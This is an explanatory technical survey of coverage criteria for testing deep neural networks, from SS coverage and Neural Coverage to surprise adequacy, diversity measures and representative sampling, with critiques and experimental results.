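Full SS coverage implies full neuron coverage at a threshold of 0. Sun and colleagues prove this using the later neuron of any covered pair. Its sum has opposite signs on the two inputs, so it must be on for one of them. The same is true of the earlier neuron, which also changes sign. The argument does not extend to a threshold such as 0.75, because a neuron can change sign and still produce only a tiny output.

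### How far a solver can fill SS coverage

Suitable pairs of inputs are hard to find, so Sun and colleagues compute them. A ReLU network is linear within one activation pattern, so linear programming can search for the smallest change to an existing image that flips the signs of the two required neurons and keeps the signs of the others. They applied this to ten randomly designed MNIST classifiers, each at least 97% accurate. A pair counts as adversarial if the two inputs are very close but the network labels them differently.

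| Neurons in each hidden layer | SS coverage | Adversarial share of test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 67, 22, 63 | 99.7% | 18.9% |
| 59, 94, 56, 45 | 98.5% | 9.5% |
| 72, 61, 70, 77 | 99.4% | 7.1% |
| 65, 99, 87, 23, 31 | 98.4% | 7.1% |
| 49, 61, 90, 21, 48 | 89.1% | 11.4% |
| 97, 83, 32 | 100% | 9.4% |
| 33, 95, 67, 43, 76 | 86.9% | 8.8% |
| 78, 62, 73, 47 | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| 87, 33, 62 | 100% | 12.0% |
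| 76, 55, 74, 98, 75 | 86.7% | 5.8% |

The three lowest coverage figures all come from networks with five hidden layers, and Sun and colleagues found that pairs deeper in a network were harder to cover. Most of the adversarial examples came from pairs in the middle layers.

Sun and colleagues consider it a strength that a solver can come so close to 100%. They want a criterion that a handful of images cannot satisfy but that a computer can still work towards. Trying every activation pattern would be more thorough, but they cite a proof that this is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks. They suggest reading the two columns together and treating a network as robust if it has high coverage and a low share of adversarial pairs.

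But SS coverage can't measure further progress in testing once it reaches 100%. Two of the networks reached 100%, with 9.4% and 12.0% of their test pairs adversarial, and their coverage would stay the same however many more failures a tester found. Coverage below 100% may be due to the solver, the choice of starting images, or SS pairs that are impossible to cover, and the percentage does not distinguish between these causes. The table also gives no adversarial rate for another search method on the same networks, so it shows that the solver finds adversarial examples, but not that targeting SS pairs is a better way to find them.

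SS coverage also has limited use for judging an existing test suite, and is more useful as a guide for creating new tests. Two photographs of different digits will rarely produce the same sign in all but one of a layer's 76 neurons. Even a large and varied test set would probably score poorly, because nobody had built its images in matching pairs.

### Combinations of neurons

Engineers who test ordinary software with many settings often try every combination of any two settings, because most failures involve only a few settings at once. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) applies this to the neurons in a layer. Any two neurons have four joint states: both on, both off, only the first on, or only the second on. The "dense" criterion measures the share of these states, across all pairs, that the test suite produces. The "sparse" criterion measures the share of pairs for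 which the suite produces all four states.

In the six-neuron network, the inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) together produce two of the four possible states for every pair of neurons within each hidden layer. Their dense coverage is therefore 50% and their sparse coverage is 0%.

*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) extends the idea across layers. Its criterion covers triplets of two neurons in one layer and one in the next, and requires tests to produce all four combinations of active and inactive for each pair in a triplet. On average across three small MNIST classifiers, ten random images reached 8.9% on this criterion and 30.5% on neuron coverage at a threshold of 0. A guided search that produced 550 images reached 31% and 98.5%, respectively.

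The new criterion saturates later, but a low score could mean either that the test suite has gaps or that some of the missing states are impossible to produce. Sekhon and Fleming report that in LeNet-1, where coverage was close to 11.6% after 550 images, most images switched on every neuron. If some neurons never switch off on any digit, no suite of digits can reach 100% coverage. The search found 483 inputs on which the three classifiers disagreed, or 87.8% of the 550 it tried. But it was looking for disagreements as well as coverage, and Sekhon and Fleming did not run it without the coverage goal, so the result does not show whether that goal helped.

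### Neural Coverage: the spread of a whole layer

Yuan and colleagues think that all these criteria keep the wrong unit. The neurons in a layer process an input together, they argue, so a criterion should describe the layer's outputs as a whole and should not reduce them to separate states. They set out eight requirements. Four concern what a criterion measures:

- the continuous output of a neuron, not just on and off;
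- the correlations between neurons;
- how the outputs of a layer are distributed;
- the density of that distribution, so that outputs in a sparsely filled area register.

The remaining requirements are practical. A criterion should be able to use training data, run as matrix arithmetic (which graphics processors do quickly), update with little computation for each new input, and have no settings for the user to choose. Yuan and colleagues assess twelve earlier criteria, and none meets all eight requirements.

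Their own criterion, Neural Coverage or NLC, uses covariance. The variance of a neuron's output is the average squared distance from its mean, so it grows as the outputs spread out. The covariance of two neurons is positive if their outputs tend to rise together, negative if one tends to rise as the other falls, and zero if there is no such linear relationship. For each layer $l$ with $m_l$ neurons, NLC adds up the absolute values of all the variances and covariances and divides by the square of the number of neurons. It then adds the layers together:

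$$NLC = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\mathrm{cov}(n_i, n_j)|.$$

For (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the six-neuron network, this gives 0.44 for the first hidden layer and 6.25 for the second, or about 6.7 in total. Adding (1, 2), which left neuron coverage at 100%, raises NLC to about 16.6. So NLC can increase with new behaviour after neuron coverage has saturated. It also increases with size alone. Replacing (0, 1) with (0, 100) in the original pair raises NLC to about 35,000, even though the same neurons are on and the same formulas apply. Pixel values have an upper limit, so images cannot inflate NLC this freely, but inputs that produce large outputs will still count for more.

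Yuan and colleagues tested NLC on suites of images. They thought a set of real test images should clearly score higher than a set of noisy copies of 100 images, even if the second set was ten times larger. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, the real images raised NLC by 6,006, the larger set of copies by 113, and a set of copies the same size as the real one by 11. Most of the other criteria gave the largest suite the highest score.

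In a second comparison, adversarial examples were expected to score higher than ordinary test images because they expose more mistakes. NLC again scored them higher. In the CIFAR-10 version of ResNet50, ordinary images raised NLC by 1.0, Carlini–Wagner examples by 2.4 and PGD examples by 22.9. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose most for ordinary images, by 2.15 percentage points, compared with 0.90 for Carlini–Wagner examples and 1.43 for PGD examples.

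They also used each criterion to guide a mutation loop like the one in DeepHunter, for up to 10,000 rounds or six hours. The loop kept an altered image only if it raised coverage and stayed within limits on pixel changes. The random baseline kept every altered image and did not limit pixel changes.

| Guide | Failures / images kept, CIFAR-10 | Failures / images kept, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 |
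| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 |
| KMNC | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| NBC | 8 / 10 | 5 / 6 |
| SNAC | 5 / 8 | 8 / 10 |
| Top-k patterns | 5,983 / 9,380 | 7,190 / 10,000 |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 |

This is the best evidence for NLC, because it beat random alteration by a wide margin under tighter limits. That may be partly because NLC has no ceiling, so the loop could keep finding images to save and alter further. The table gives much less support to the idea that finer criteria are always better. Xie and colleagues had found neuron coverage the weakest guide overall, but here it led to hundreds of times more failures than NBC or SNAC, and KMNC led to none. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to normalisation, a common step in modern networks that keeps outputs within a narrow range. Random alterations then seldom push a neuron's output outside the range recorded on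 the training data.

### The 2026 critique of NLC

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, accept that this last experiment was properly designed. They dispute whether NLC is a coverage criterion at all, and whether the comparisons of test suites prove what Yuan and colleagues claim.

Adding a test to a suite cannot undo what the other tests have covered, so coverage should never fall when a suite grows. This property is called monotonicity, and variance lacks it. Suppose two tests make a neuron output 10 and −10, which gives a variance of 100. Adding two more tests, with outputs of 5 and −5, lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger suite includes both original tests.

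Yuan and colleagues knew of this problem, so they updated the figure only when it increases. In the example, the outputs of 5 and −5 would then not count. But Kim and colleagues point out that the result now depends on the order of the tests. If 5 and −5 come first, they raise the variance from 0 to 25, and the loop keeps them. When 10 and −10 follow, the same four tests give a variance of 62.5 instead of 100.

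To measure the effect in real networks, Kim and colleagues shuffled each test set and recalculated NLC 20 times. The gap between the highest and lowest values was 0.84% to 4.22% of the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet. These differences are too small to change the result of the ImageNet comparison above, where the real images scored more than fifty times as high as the copies. But they make it hard to tell whether a few extra tests have improved a suite, which a tester needs to know when deciding whether to stop.

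NLC also has no maximum, so it avoids saturation but can't provide the percentage that made neuron coverage attractive as a stopping rule. Yuan and colleagues chose not to set a maximum because nobody can rule out all mistakes, and they advise developers to push the value as high as they can. Kim and colleagues reply that this gives no guidance on when testing is sufficient. They regard NLC as more suitable for guiding test generators, or for comparing suites if its dependence on order can be fixed.

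Another objection concerns the sum of absolute values. A covariance matrix, the table of all variances and covariances in a layer, contains a lot of information about how neurons relate to each other, and adding up its entries loses most of it. Kim and colleagues give two matrices as an example:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

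In one matrix, the middle neuron is correlated with both of the others, while in the other matrix it is correlated with neither. The entries of each matrix add up to 16, so NLC treats them as equal. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant instead, which measures the volume the outputs spread over. Here the determinants are 56 and 48. They acknowledge that the determinant is slower to compute and would not solve the problems of order or an upper limit. Another drawback is that a single neuron with constant output, such as a ReLU neuron that never switches on, makes the determinant of its whole layer zero.

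Adding the layers together causes a similar loss. In every network that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total. (In the six-neuron example, the second hidden layer supplied 93%.) A test suite could explore the earlier layers much more thoroughly and barely change the total. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately, just as reports on ordinary software give coverage file by file.

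The remaining objection is to the "correct" order of the suites. Kim and colleagues argue that coverage, variety and the power to expose faults are different things. A suite of only adversarial examples may expose many mistakes but leave nearly everything the network does in normal use untested, so its coverage need not be higher.

They offer two counterexamples. In the first, they used 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 network, which are versions with deliberate faults that imitate developers' mistakes. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that ordinary test images should score higher than images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answer. The ordinary images detected 44 of the mutants, and the weakly altered ones detected 46. That difference is too small to establish that the altered images are better tests, but the result does show that they aren't obviously worse.

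Their second counterexample is less convincing. They compared histograms of neuron outputs and found that noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images gave almost the same average histogram as the full test set. The average for copies of 100 images from a single cluster of similar images differed from the full set's about 190 times as much. But a random sample's average will usually be close to the whole set's, even if the sample is less varied. It still seems reasonable to assume that 10,000 different photographs are more diverse than 10,000 noisy copies of 100. Kim and colleagues do establish that a criterion can pass this test without measuring how much of a network's behaviour remains untested.

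### What the finer criteria cost to compute

Yuan and colleagues timed most of these measures on the same machine, with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and ResNet50. They had first rewritten the older criteria as matrix arithmetic, which made them more than 100 times faster to compute.

| Criterion | Time for 10,000 images |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 2.3 seconds |
| SNAC | 2.3 seconds |
| NBC | 2.4 seconds |
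| TKNC | 3.6 seconds |
| NLC | 4.4 seconds |
| KMNC | 8.3 seconds |
| Top-k patterns | 431.5 seconds |

The criteria based on a neuron's normal range also need one pass through the training data, which for ImageNet means more than a million images. Memory can be a bigger problem than time. *DeepGauge* counts 94,059 neurons in its ResNet-50, so KMNC with 10,000 sections per neuron must track about 940 million sections. NLC stores one matrix per layer, and the matrix for a layer of 2,048 neurons has about 4.2 million entries.

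With criteria based on combinations of neurons, the number of items to cover grows even faster. LeNet-5 has 268 neurons but 651,720 of the triplets that Sekhon and Fleming count, and updating their coverage took 2.08 seconds on average. They had not tried the method on larger networks.

SS coverage takes the most computation to achieve, because it requires a suitable pair of inputs for each pair of neurons. The last network in the table of ten has 378 hidden neurons but 22,852 pairs between neighbouring hidden layers. Each call to the solver took between half a second and one second on a laptop, so one call per pair would take about four and a half hours. Sun and colleagues got similar results when they kept only the ten strongest connections into each neuron, which would reduce this network's pairs to 3,020.

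Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the solver does not work for very large networks, or for those that use certain smooth functions in place of ReLU. For these they use a gradient-based search instead, which may not find a pair even when one exists. On VGG16, a large ImageNet classifier, they grouped the neurons and sampled 2,000 pairs of groups. Yuan and colleagues left SS coverage out of their experiments because they found it infeasible to compute for modern networks.

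## The case against counting neurons, and what critics would measure instead

Finer criteria change what testers count inside a network, but they still assume, as ordinary software testing does, that testing one input gives evidence about other inputs that exercise the same part of the system. Critics think this assumption fails for neural networks. Some also doubt that a single neuron is a meaningful unit to count. Most of their alternatives compare the test inputs with one another, with the training data or with the inputs the network will receive in use.

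### Whether similar activity means similar results

A coverage criterion divides the space of possible inputs into cells, such as all the inputs that activate the same combination of neurons. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) did a preliminary exploration of this finely divided space in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. They found adversarial examples throughout it, while the available natural inputs were very sparse. They concluded that coverage-guided tools probably find failures because they search for adversarial examples, not because they reach high coverage.

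A longer paper from the same group explains what this would undermine. Code coverage works, according to Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, for two reasons:

- either all the inputs that cover the same part of a program cause an error or none of them do, so one test can stand for the rest;
- high coverage makes the tests varied, so they reach corners where rare errors may hide.

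A coverage criterion divides a network's inputs into cells. If almost every cell contains adversarial examples, testing one input doesn't show how the network handles the others in its cell. Suppose a network gets 10% of its inputs wrong, and there are ten cells of equal size. If all the failures are in one cell, ten tests, one per cell, are certain to include a failure, whereas ten random tests have a 65% chance of including one. But if 10% of the inputs in every cell are failures, one test per cell also gives a 65% chance, so covering every cell is no better than testing at random.

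Natural inputs may cover only a tiny fraction of the conceivable on-off patterns in a network's neurons. Even if each of MNIST's 70,000 images produced a different pattern in the 52 neurons of LeNet-1, the images would cover about one in 64 billion of the conceivable patterns, though the trained network may be unable to produce most of these.

*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022) reports that Li and colleagues think structural criteria may be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for natural failures. These criteria sort inputs into cells. A cell large enough to hold many natural images can also hold adversarial versions of them, so it mixes inputs the network gets right with inputs it gets wrong. If the cells are smaller, most contain no natural input, and natural failures are rare to begin with.

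A tester who cares only about natural inputs might not mind adversarial examples in a cell, as long as the network gets the natural inputs there either all right or all wrong. It matters more to that tester that Li and colleagues, in their first experiments with natural inputs, also found no correlation between a test set's structural coverage and the number of its images that the network got wrong.

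Results from the tools themselves support part of the critics' argument. DeepXplore found more disagreements without its coverage term, as one would expect if they came from the search for disagreements rather than from coverage. TensorFuzz's result is harder for critics to explain, because the tool altered images at random, with no attack to push them towards a mistake, and still did better than plain random search. Guidance from a network's internal activity can therefore help find some faults, although TensorFuzz did not count neurons.

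In ordinary code, too, inputs that run the same statements don't always all pass or all fail. In Hayhurst and colleagues' example, two inputs run the same faulty statements, but only one fails. Still, some faults, such as a line that always divides by zero, affect every input that reaches them. Li and colleagues see no obvious feature of a neural network that groups inputs as naturally as a program's branches do.

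### What an active neuron tells a tester

Pei and colleagues assumed that each neuron picks out its own feature of the input. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) reply that the neurons in a layer work together, and that many respond to a mixture of unrelated things, such as the cats, foxes and cars in an illustration they take from Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017). Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that neurons deeper in a network are more likely to encode one distinct feature.

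High coverage is less informative when a single neuron responds to unrelated things. If a neuron responds to both cars and foxes, a photograph of a car covers it even if no test contains a fox. A similar problem arises when a network uses several neurons together to represent one thing. Suppose one neuron represents an animal, another represents a road sign, and the two together represent a vehicle. A picture of an animal and a picture of a sign would cover both neurons without testing the network on a vehicle. These problems affect low coverage less, because an inactive neuron's contribution is untested whatever the neuron represents.

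Harel-Canada and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that every neuron encodes one feature. In a driving network, one neuron might detect vehicles and another stop signs. A single photograph with both a vehicle and a stop sign activates both neurons, so both are covered. A test suite containing only that photograph would still have no stop sign on an empty road, no vehicle without a sign and no empty road. A network that brakes for the car ahead but ignores the sign could pass.

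A test suite can reach full neuron coverage with a single on-off pattern, the one in which every neuron is on, and it never needs a test in which a particular neuron is off. A network with $n$ neurons has up to $2^n$ such patterns, which is a 144-digit number for the smallest network that Harel-Canada and colleagues studied, with 478 neurons.

In some networks, no single input can activate every neuron. In the six-neuron network, A2 is on only if $b$ is negative, and A3 only if $a$ is smaller than $b$. If both are on, $a$ and $b$ are both negative and A1 must be off, so full coverage takes at least two inputs. *NCCR* (2025) describes a similar limit in LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, where no single digit image came close to 100% coverage. It also confirms Pei and colleagues' finding that images of the same digit activate similar neurons.

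*NCCR* concludes from this that each class has its own expected level of coverage and that raising coverage blindly is unreasonable. That conclusion applies to a tool that alters one image to switch on neurons that are normally off for its class, but not to a whole test suite, whose coverage can rise simply because the tester adds ordinary images of more classes.

Critics also object that neuron coverage cannot reveal what the network failed to learn. According to *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), high coverage implies that the tests exercise many of the features the network learned in training, but this may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. If no training image contained fog, the network may have no neuron that responds to fog, and a test suite without fog could still cover every neuron. Code coverage has the same limitation. A leap-year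 function that lacks the rule for century years can reach full statement coverage without a test of 1900, because statement coverage counts only the lines that were written.

Defenders of neuron coverage can reply that code coverage also ignores combinations. A program with 20 separate if-statements can have more than a million paths, yet two tests may be enough to take every branch in both directions. Branch coverage is still useful because it shows which code no test has run. By the same reasoning, a neuron that no test has activated indicates a gap in the testing, even if full coverage proves little.

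This reply is fair, since none of the objections makes low coverage reassuring. But a tester can learn more from an unexecuted line than from an inactive neuron. The tester can read the line, work out which input would reach it and decide what the output should be. A neuron has no readable condition, and if no natural input ever activates it, the tests may not be missing anything. The precedent from ordinary software is also weaker than it seems, because Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), cited by Harel-Canada and colleagues, found that code coverage is not strongly correlated with how effective a test suite is.

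### Surprise: distance from the training data

Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo proposed surprise adequacy in 2019. Like neuron coverage, it uses the network's internal activity, but it measures how unusual that activity is compared with the training data. The tester runs the training and test inputs through the network and records the outputs of a chosen set of neurons as a list of numbers for each input. There are two ways to score how unusual a test input's list is compared with the training lists.

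The distance-based score is

$$DSA(x) = \frac{\lVert a(x) - a(x_{same}) \rVert}{\lVert a(x_{same}) - a(x_{other}) \rVert}.$$

Here $a(x)$ is the list for test input $x$, and the bars denote straight-line distance. The input $x_{same}$ is the training input with the list closest to $a(x)$ in the class that the network assigned to $x$. The input $x_{other}$ is the training input from any other class with the list closest to that of $x_{same}$. Suppose the network reads an image as a 4. If the image's list is 5 units from that of the nearest training 4, and that 4 is 10 units from the nearest training image of another digit, the score is 0.5. An image whose list is 30 units from that of the same 4 would score 3.

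The likelihood-based score estimates how common each kind of activity is by placing a small smooth bump at every training list and adding the bumps together. If $f$ is the resulting density, the score is $-\log f(a(x))$, so rarer activity scores higher.

Surprise coverage then divides the range of scores, up to a maximum the tester sets, into equal intervals and measures the share of intervals that contain at least one test. With four intervals between 0 and 2, tests scoring 0.2, 0.3 and 1.1 reach two of them, so coverage is 50%. Each input can reach only one interval, so a suite needs at least as many inputs as there are intervals to reach 100%. Neuron coverage has no such minimum, because one input can activate many neurons.

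But a single score doesn't show in what way an input is unusual. A digit with a missing stroke and a digit under heavy noise may be equally far from the training data, and whichever is tested second then adds nothing to coverage. The score also doesn't distinguish a rare but realistic image from a meaningless one, so a tester can fill the upper intervals one after another by gradually distorting an image.

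The evidence that surprise helps estimate accuracy is poor. Li and colleagues tried to estimate a network's accuracy from a small sample by grouping test inputs by their surprise values, and found the grouping ineffective. Yan and colleagues (2020) are more favourable, finding that structural and non-structural coverage complement each other. That would be a reason to use surprise alongside neuron criteria rather than in place of them.

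### Diversity of the test inputs

Another option is to ignore the tested network altogether. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, measure how much the test images differ from one another. They use a separate image network, VGG-16, to turn each image into a list of numbers that describes features such as shapes and colours. If these lists are the rows of a matrix $V$, the geometric diversity of the set is

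$$G = \det(V V^{T}).$$

Diversity is the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the rows. For two images, this is the squared area of a parallelogram. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a diversity of 1. The rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which point in more similar directions, give 0.36, and two identical rows give 0.

The formula gives any set that contains a duplicate a diversity of zero, so the tester has to remove duplicates. It also gives zero when a set has more images than features, so larger sets need a layer of VGG-16 that provides more features.

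Aghababaeyan and colleagues first checked whether geometric diversity responds to obvious variety. They took sets of 100 images from one class and replaced some of them with images from a second class, then a third, until all ten classes were present. Geometric diversity rose at every step. The standard deviation of the features rose less steadily. A measure based on how well the set compresses did not rise consistently, and took about an hour to compute for each set.

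#### Counting faults instead of failures

They then needed a way to count faults, since many failures can share one cause. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the training and test images that the network gets wrong.
2. Describe each one by its VGG-16 features, its correct class and the network's wrong answer.
3. Compress these descriptions into fewer numbers and group images that lie close together.
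4. Treat each group as one fault, and drop images that fit no group.

This gave between 85 and 187 faults for each of six combinations of network and dataset. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, it grouped the mistakes, including 1,215 on test images, into 85 faults.

To check whether the groups reflect causes of the errors, Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained two CIFAR-10 networks. Each time, they added 85% of the images in one group to the training data and tested the network on the remaining 15%. The original networks got all of these images wrong. After retraining, average accuracy was 66.6% on the same group and 27.7% on the other groups for one network, and 69.0% and 29.8% for the other. The difference suggests that images in a group share a cause. But the groups aren't fully separate, because retraining on one also corrected more than a quarter of the images in the others. Some of that improvement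 may come from retraining itself, which can change a network's answers on difficult images regardless of which images are added. The check covered only the ten largest groups for each network.

#### How diversity compared with coverage

For each combination of network and dataset, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They measured whether sets with a higher score also revealed more faults, using a rank correlation. Across the 30 settings, the measures had a statistically significant positive correlation this often:

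| Measure | Settings out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the features | 10 |
| KMNC | 5 |
| TKNC | 4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| NBC | 2 |
| SNAC | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0 |

Geometric diversity is the most consistent measure, but its correlations are weak. In four of the six combinations, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.39. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in rank, so a tester who picks the more diverse of two suites will often pick the one that reveals fewer faults. The counts of significant correlations also exaggerate some of the differences between measures. With 60 test sets, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be significant. In one CIFAR-10 network, TKNC had a higher correlation than geometric diversity at two of the five set sizes, including 0.36 against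 0.32 for sets of 200 images.

The diversity correlations are also surprisingly uniform. With 60 test sets per setting, chance alone would normally scatter them by about 0.12 around the true value, but they vary by much less. A replication with more test sets would show whether the consistency is real.

The diversity score and the groups of failures both come from VGG-16 features, so a test set may reach more groups simply because it spreads widely over those features. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked this by grouping all the test images for two networks, including the ones the networks got right. Test sets that reached more of these general groups did not reach more faults, which is somewhat reassuring. A stronger check would use different features for the diversity score and the grouping.

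The choice to count faults also matters. In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the share of images that a network got wrong and either diversity or coverage. Diversity therefore seems to help testers find different kinds of mistake, not more mistakes in total. Finding different kinds is more useful to a developer deciding what to fix, provided the groups of mistakes counted as faults really correspond to causes.

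Odd inputs can also raise geometric diversity. The formula doesn't require images to suit the network's task, so adding photographs of furniture could raise the diversity score of a test suite for a digit classifier. The images in this experiment all came from the datasets' own test sets, so the correlations support choosing varied images from realistic data, but not adding strange ones to raise the score.

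### Coverage of a learned input space

Diversity has no natural maximum, so testers cannot use it to determine what is still missing. Some critics of neuron counting keep the idea of coverage but apply it to a map of the possible inputs. Byun, Heimdahl and colleagues define a criterion of this kind that does not depend on the tested network. They point out that developers retrain networks often, which makes it burdensome to keep measuring coverage of the internal parts. In their experiments, the new criterion gave results comparable to those of several structural criteria. This is modest support, because structural criteria rarely tracked faults in Aghababaeyan and colleagues' experiment.

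Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give a procedure that is easy to follow in detail. It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an input into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the input from that list. They applied it to MNIST digits, some of them rotated by up to 90 degrees:

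1. Train an autoencoder on upright digits, compressing each image to 32 numbers.
2. Compress all the images, upright and rotated, and reduce each list to two numbers that keep as much of the variation as possible. This places every image on a flat map.
3. Divide the map into 25 equal regions.
4. Give each image four attributes: its region, its digit, whether that digit has a closed loop, and which of four brightness groups it belongs to.
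5. List the six pairs of attribute values in each image, such as "a 7 in region 12", and check whether the upright training images contain every pair.

An image counts as uncovered if the training images lack at least one of its pairs. Cody and colleagues trained a classifier on upright digits, where it reached 99% accuracy, and tested it on rotated ones. At 45 degrees, it got 49% of the covered images right but 18% of the 1,683 uncovered images. At 15 degrees, the figures were 96% and 81%. The method therefore picks out harder images among those rotated by the same angle, which is better evidence than a comparison between different angles.

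Cody and colleagues also present their results as rebutting Li and colleagues' claim that coverage and natural failures are uncorrelated. As the rotation angle increased from 0 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 99% to 17%, and the share of the upright images' pairs missing from the rotated images rose from 0 to 28%.

The rebuttal doesn't work because Li and colleagues were writing about the activity of neurons inside the tested network, while Cody and colleagues measured attributes of its inputs. Cody and colleagues argue that this is equivalent to looking at the network's input layer, but the regions come from a separate autoencoder, and two of the other attributes come from the label. The rotation also affects both coverage and failures, so the two would move together even if they had no connection at any given angle.

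Another difficulty is the direction of the comparison, because a tester would want to know how much of the *test* data is new to the network, and that figure did not follow accuracy. At rotations of 15, 60 and 75 degrees, 7% of the rotated images' pairs were missing from the upright images, while accuracy was 95%, 27% and 20% respectively.

The result also depended on choosing the right attributes. When Cody and colleagues left out the map region, the correlation disappeared, because the remaining attributes hardly change when a digit is rotated. A tester who did not suspect that rotation mattered might have chosen attributes that missed it. The method does not save any labelling, because the digit is one of the attributes and the tester needs a label for each image before checking whether the image is covered.

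Meaningless inputs can also inflate coverage of a map of inputs. An autoencoder assigns a list of numbers to any image, even random noise, so a meaningless image can land in an empty region and count as covering it. A tester can reduce this risk by running the second half of the autoencoder on a point in the empty region, which produces a new image that resembles the training data more closely than free changes to pixels would. But a point between the 4s and the 9s may produce a shape that nobody can label, which leaves the tester without an oracle. If the data used to build the map leaves out some kind of input, the map may have no region for it, so even full coverage could miss it.

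### Estimating accuracy from a representative sample

Li and colleagues would change the goal of testing to estimating how often a network will be right in a particular setting, because they regard some wrong answers as an expected part of statistical learning. Their example is a hospital that wants to use a network trained elsewhere to judge whether MRI images show malignant disease. The hospital can collect many images, but confirming the correct answer may require a biopsy, so it needs an accurate estimate from few labeled images.

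They keep part of the reasoning behind code coverage. Let $H$ be 1 if the network's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $Z$ be the group that an input belongs to. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(H) = E[\mathrm{Var}(H \mid Z)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[H \mid Z]).$$

The variance on the left determines how uncertain an estimate from a simple random sample is. The first term on the right is the variation within groups, and the second is the variation between them. A sample that represents every group in its correct proportion removes the second term. For a network with 90% accuracy, the total variance is 0.09. If the network gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong, the variation within groups is zero, and one label per group gives an exact answer. If it is 90% accurate on every group, the variation between groups is zero, and grouping doesn't help.

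Grouping images by the network's confidence in its answers, an obvious method, worked well when the network suited the new data but was much less accurate when the network did not, which is when a hospital most needs the test. Li and colleagues instead use the outputs of the last hidden layer. They divide each neuron's output range into sections, then choose a small set of images whose outputs are spread over those sections in nearly the same proportions as those of the full collection. People label only the chosen images. The method uses the same kind of sections as KMNC, but it tries to match how often natural inputs fall into each section rather than reach every section once.

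The method needed about half as many labelled images as simple random sampling to reach the same precision. On two large ImageNet classifiers, 180 labelled images gave an accuracy estimate with a standard deviation of a little over two percentage points. For a network that is 75% accurate, a simple random sample of that size would give a standard deviation of about 3.2 points.

Odd inputs can't inflate this measure, because the tester selects only from data collected in use and a better score means a closer match to that data. But the method gives testers little information about rare failures. If a network fails on one input in 10,000, a simple random sample of 180 has less than a 2% chance of containing such an input, and a sample chosen to match the most common kinds of activity is not designed to do better. The method also requires data from the intended setting, which a developer may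 not have before release.

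## How few and how simple the inputs that reach full coverage can be

A handful of inputs can bring neuron coverage to 100% when the activation threshold is 0, while thousands of natural images often leave it well below 100% when the threshold is 0.75. Researchers published both kinds of result between 2017 and 2022, mostly for image classifiers and driving networks that are small by 2026 standards.

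### Full coverage from nine digits

Pei and colleagues measured how long DeepXplore took to reach full coverage at its default threshold of 0. They averaged the times over ten runs, and each range covers the three networks for that task.

| Task | Seed inputs | Time to 100% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 9 | 6.6 to 7.6 seconds |
| ImageNet photographs | 35 | 42.7 to 45.3 seconds |
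| Driving | 12 | 9.8 to 12.3 seconds |
| PDF malware | 6 | 23.2 to 31.1 seconds |
| Android malware | 16 | 152.9 to 196.4 seconds |

For the three image tasks, DeepXplore left out the fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, because some of their neurons were very hard to activate. The malware detectors' hidden layers are all fully connected, so the count for those networks must have included them. Six PDF files were therefore enough to reach full coverage in networks with up to 802 neurons.

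Nine seeds can produce more than nine tests, because DeepXplore returns to the first seed after it has used the last one. But Pei and colleagues allowed only changes in brightness here, so every digit test was one of the same nine pictures made lighter or darker.

Brightness alone can raise coverage so much because it shifts the weighted sums in the first layer. If every pixel rises by $c$, a neuron's sum changes by $c$ times the total of its weights. For example, a neuron might have weights 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4 and a bias of −0.2. On three black pixels (value 0), its sum is −0.2 and it is off. On three grey pixels (value 0.6), its sum is 0.24 − 0.2 = 0.04 and it is on, although the picture contains no new shape.

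Enough brightening turns an image completely white. When Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the public code of DeepXplore and DeepTest, this happened to many of the driving scenes, which kept their original steering angles. A white image can activate neurons, but nobody can tell from it how a car should steer.

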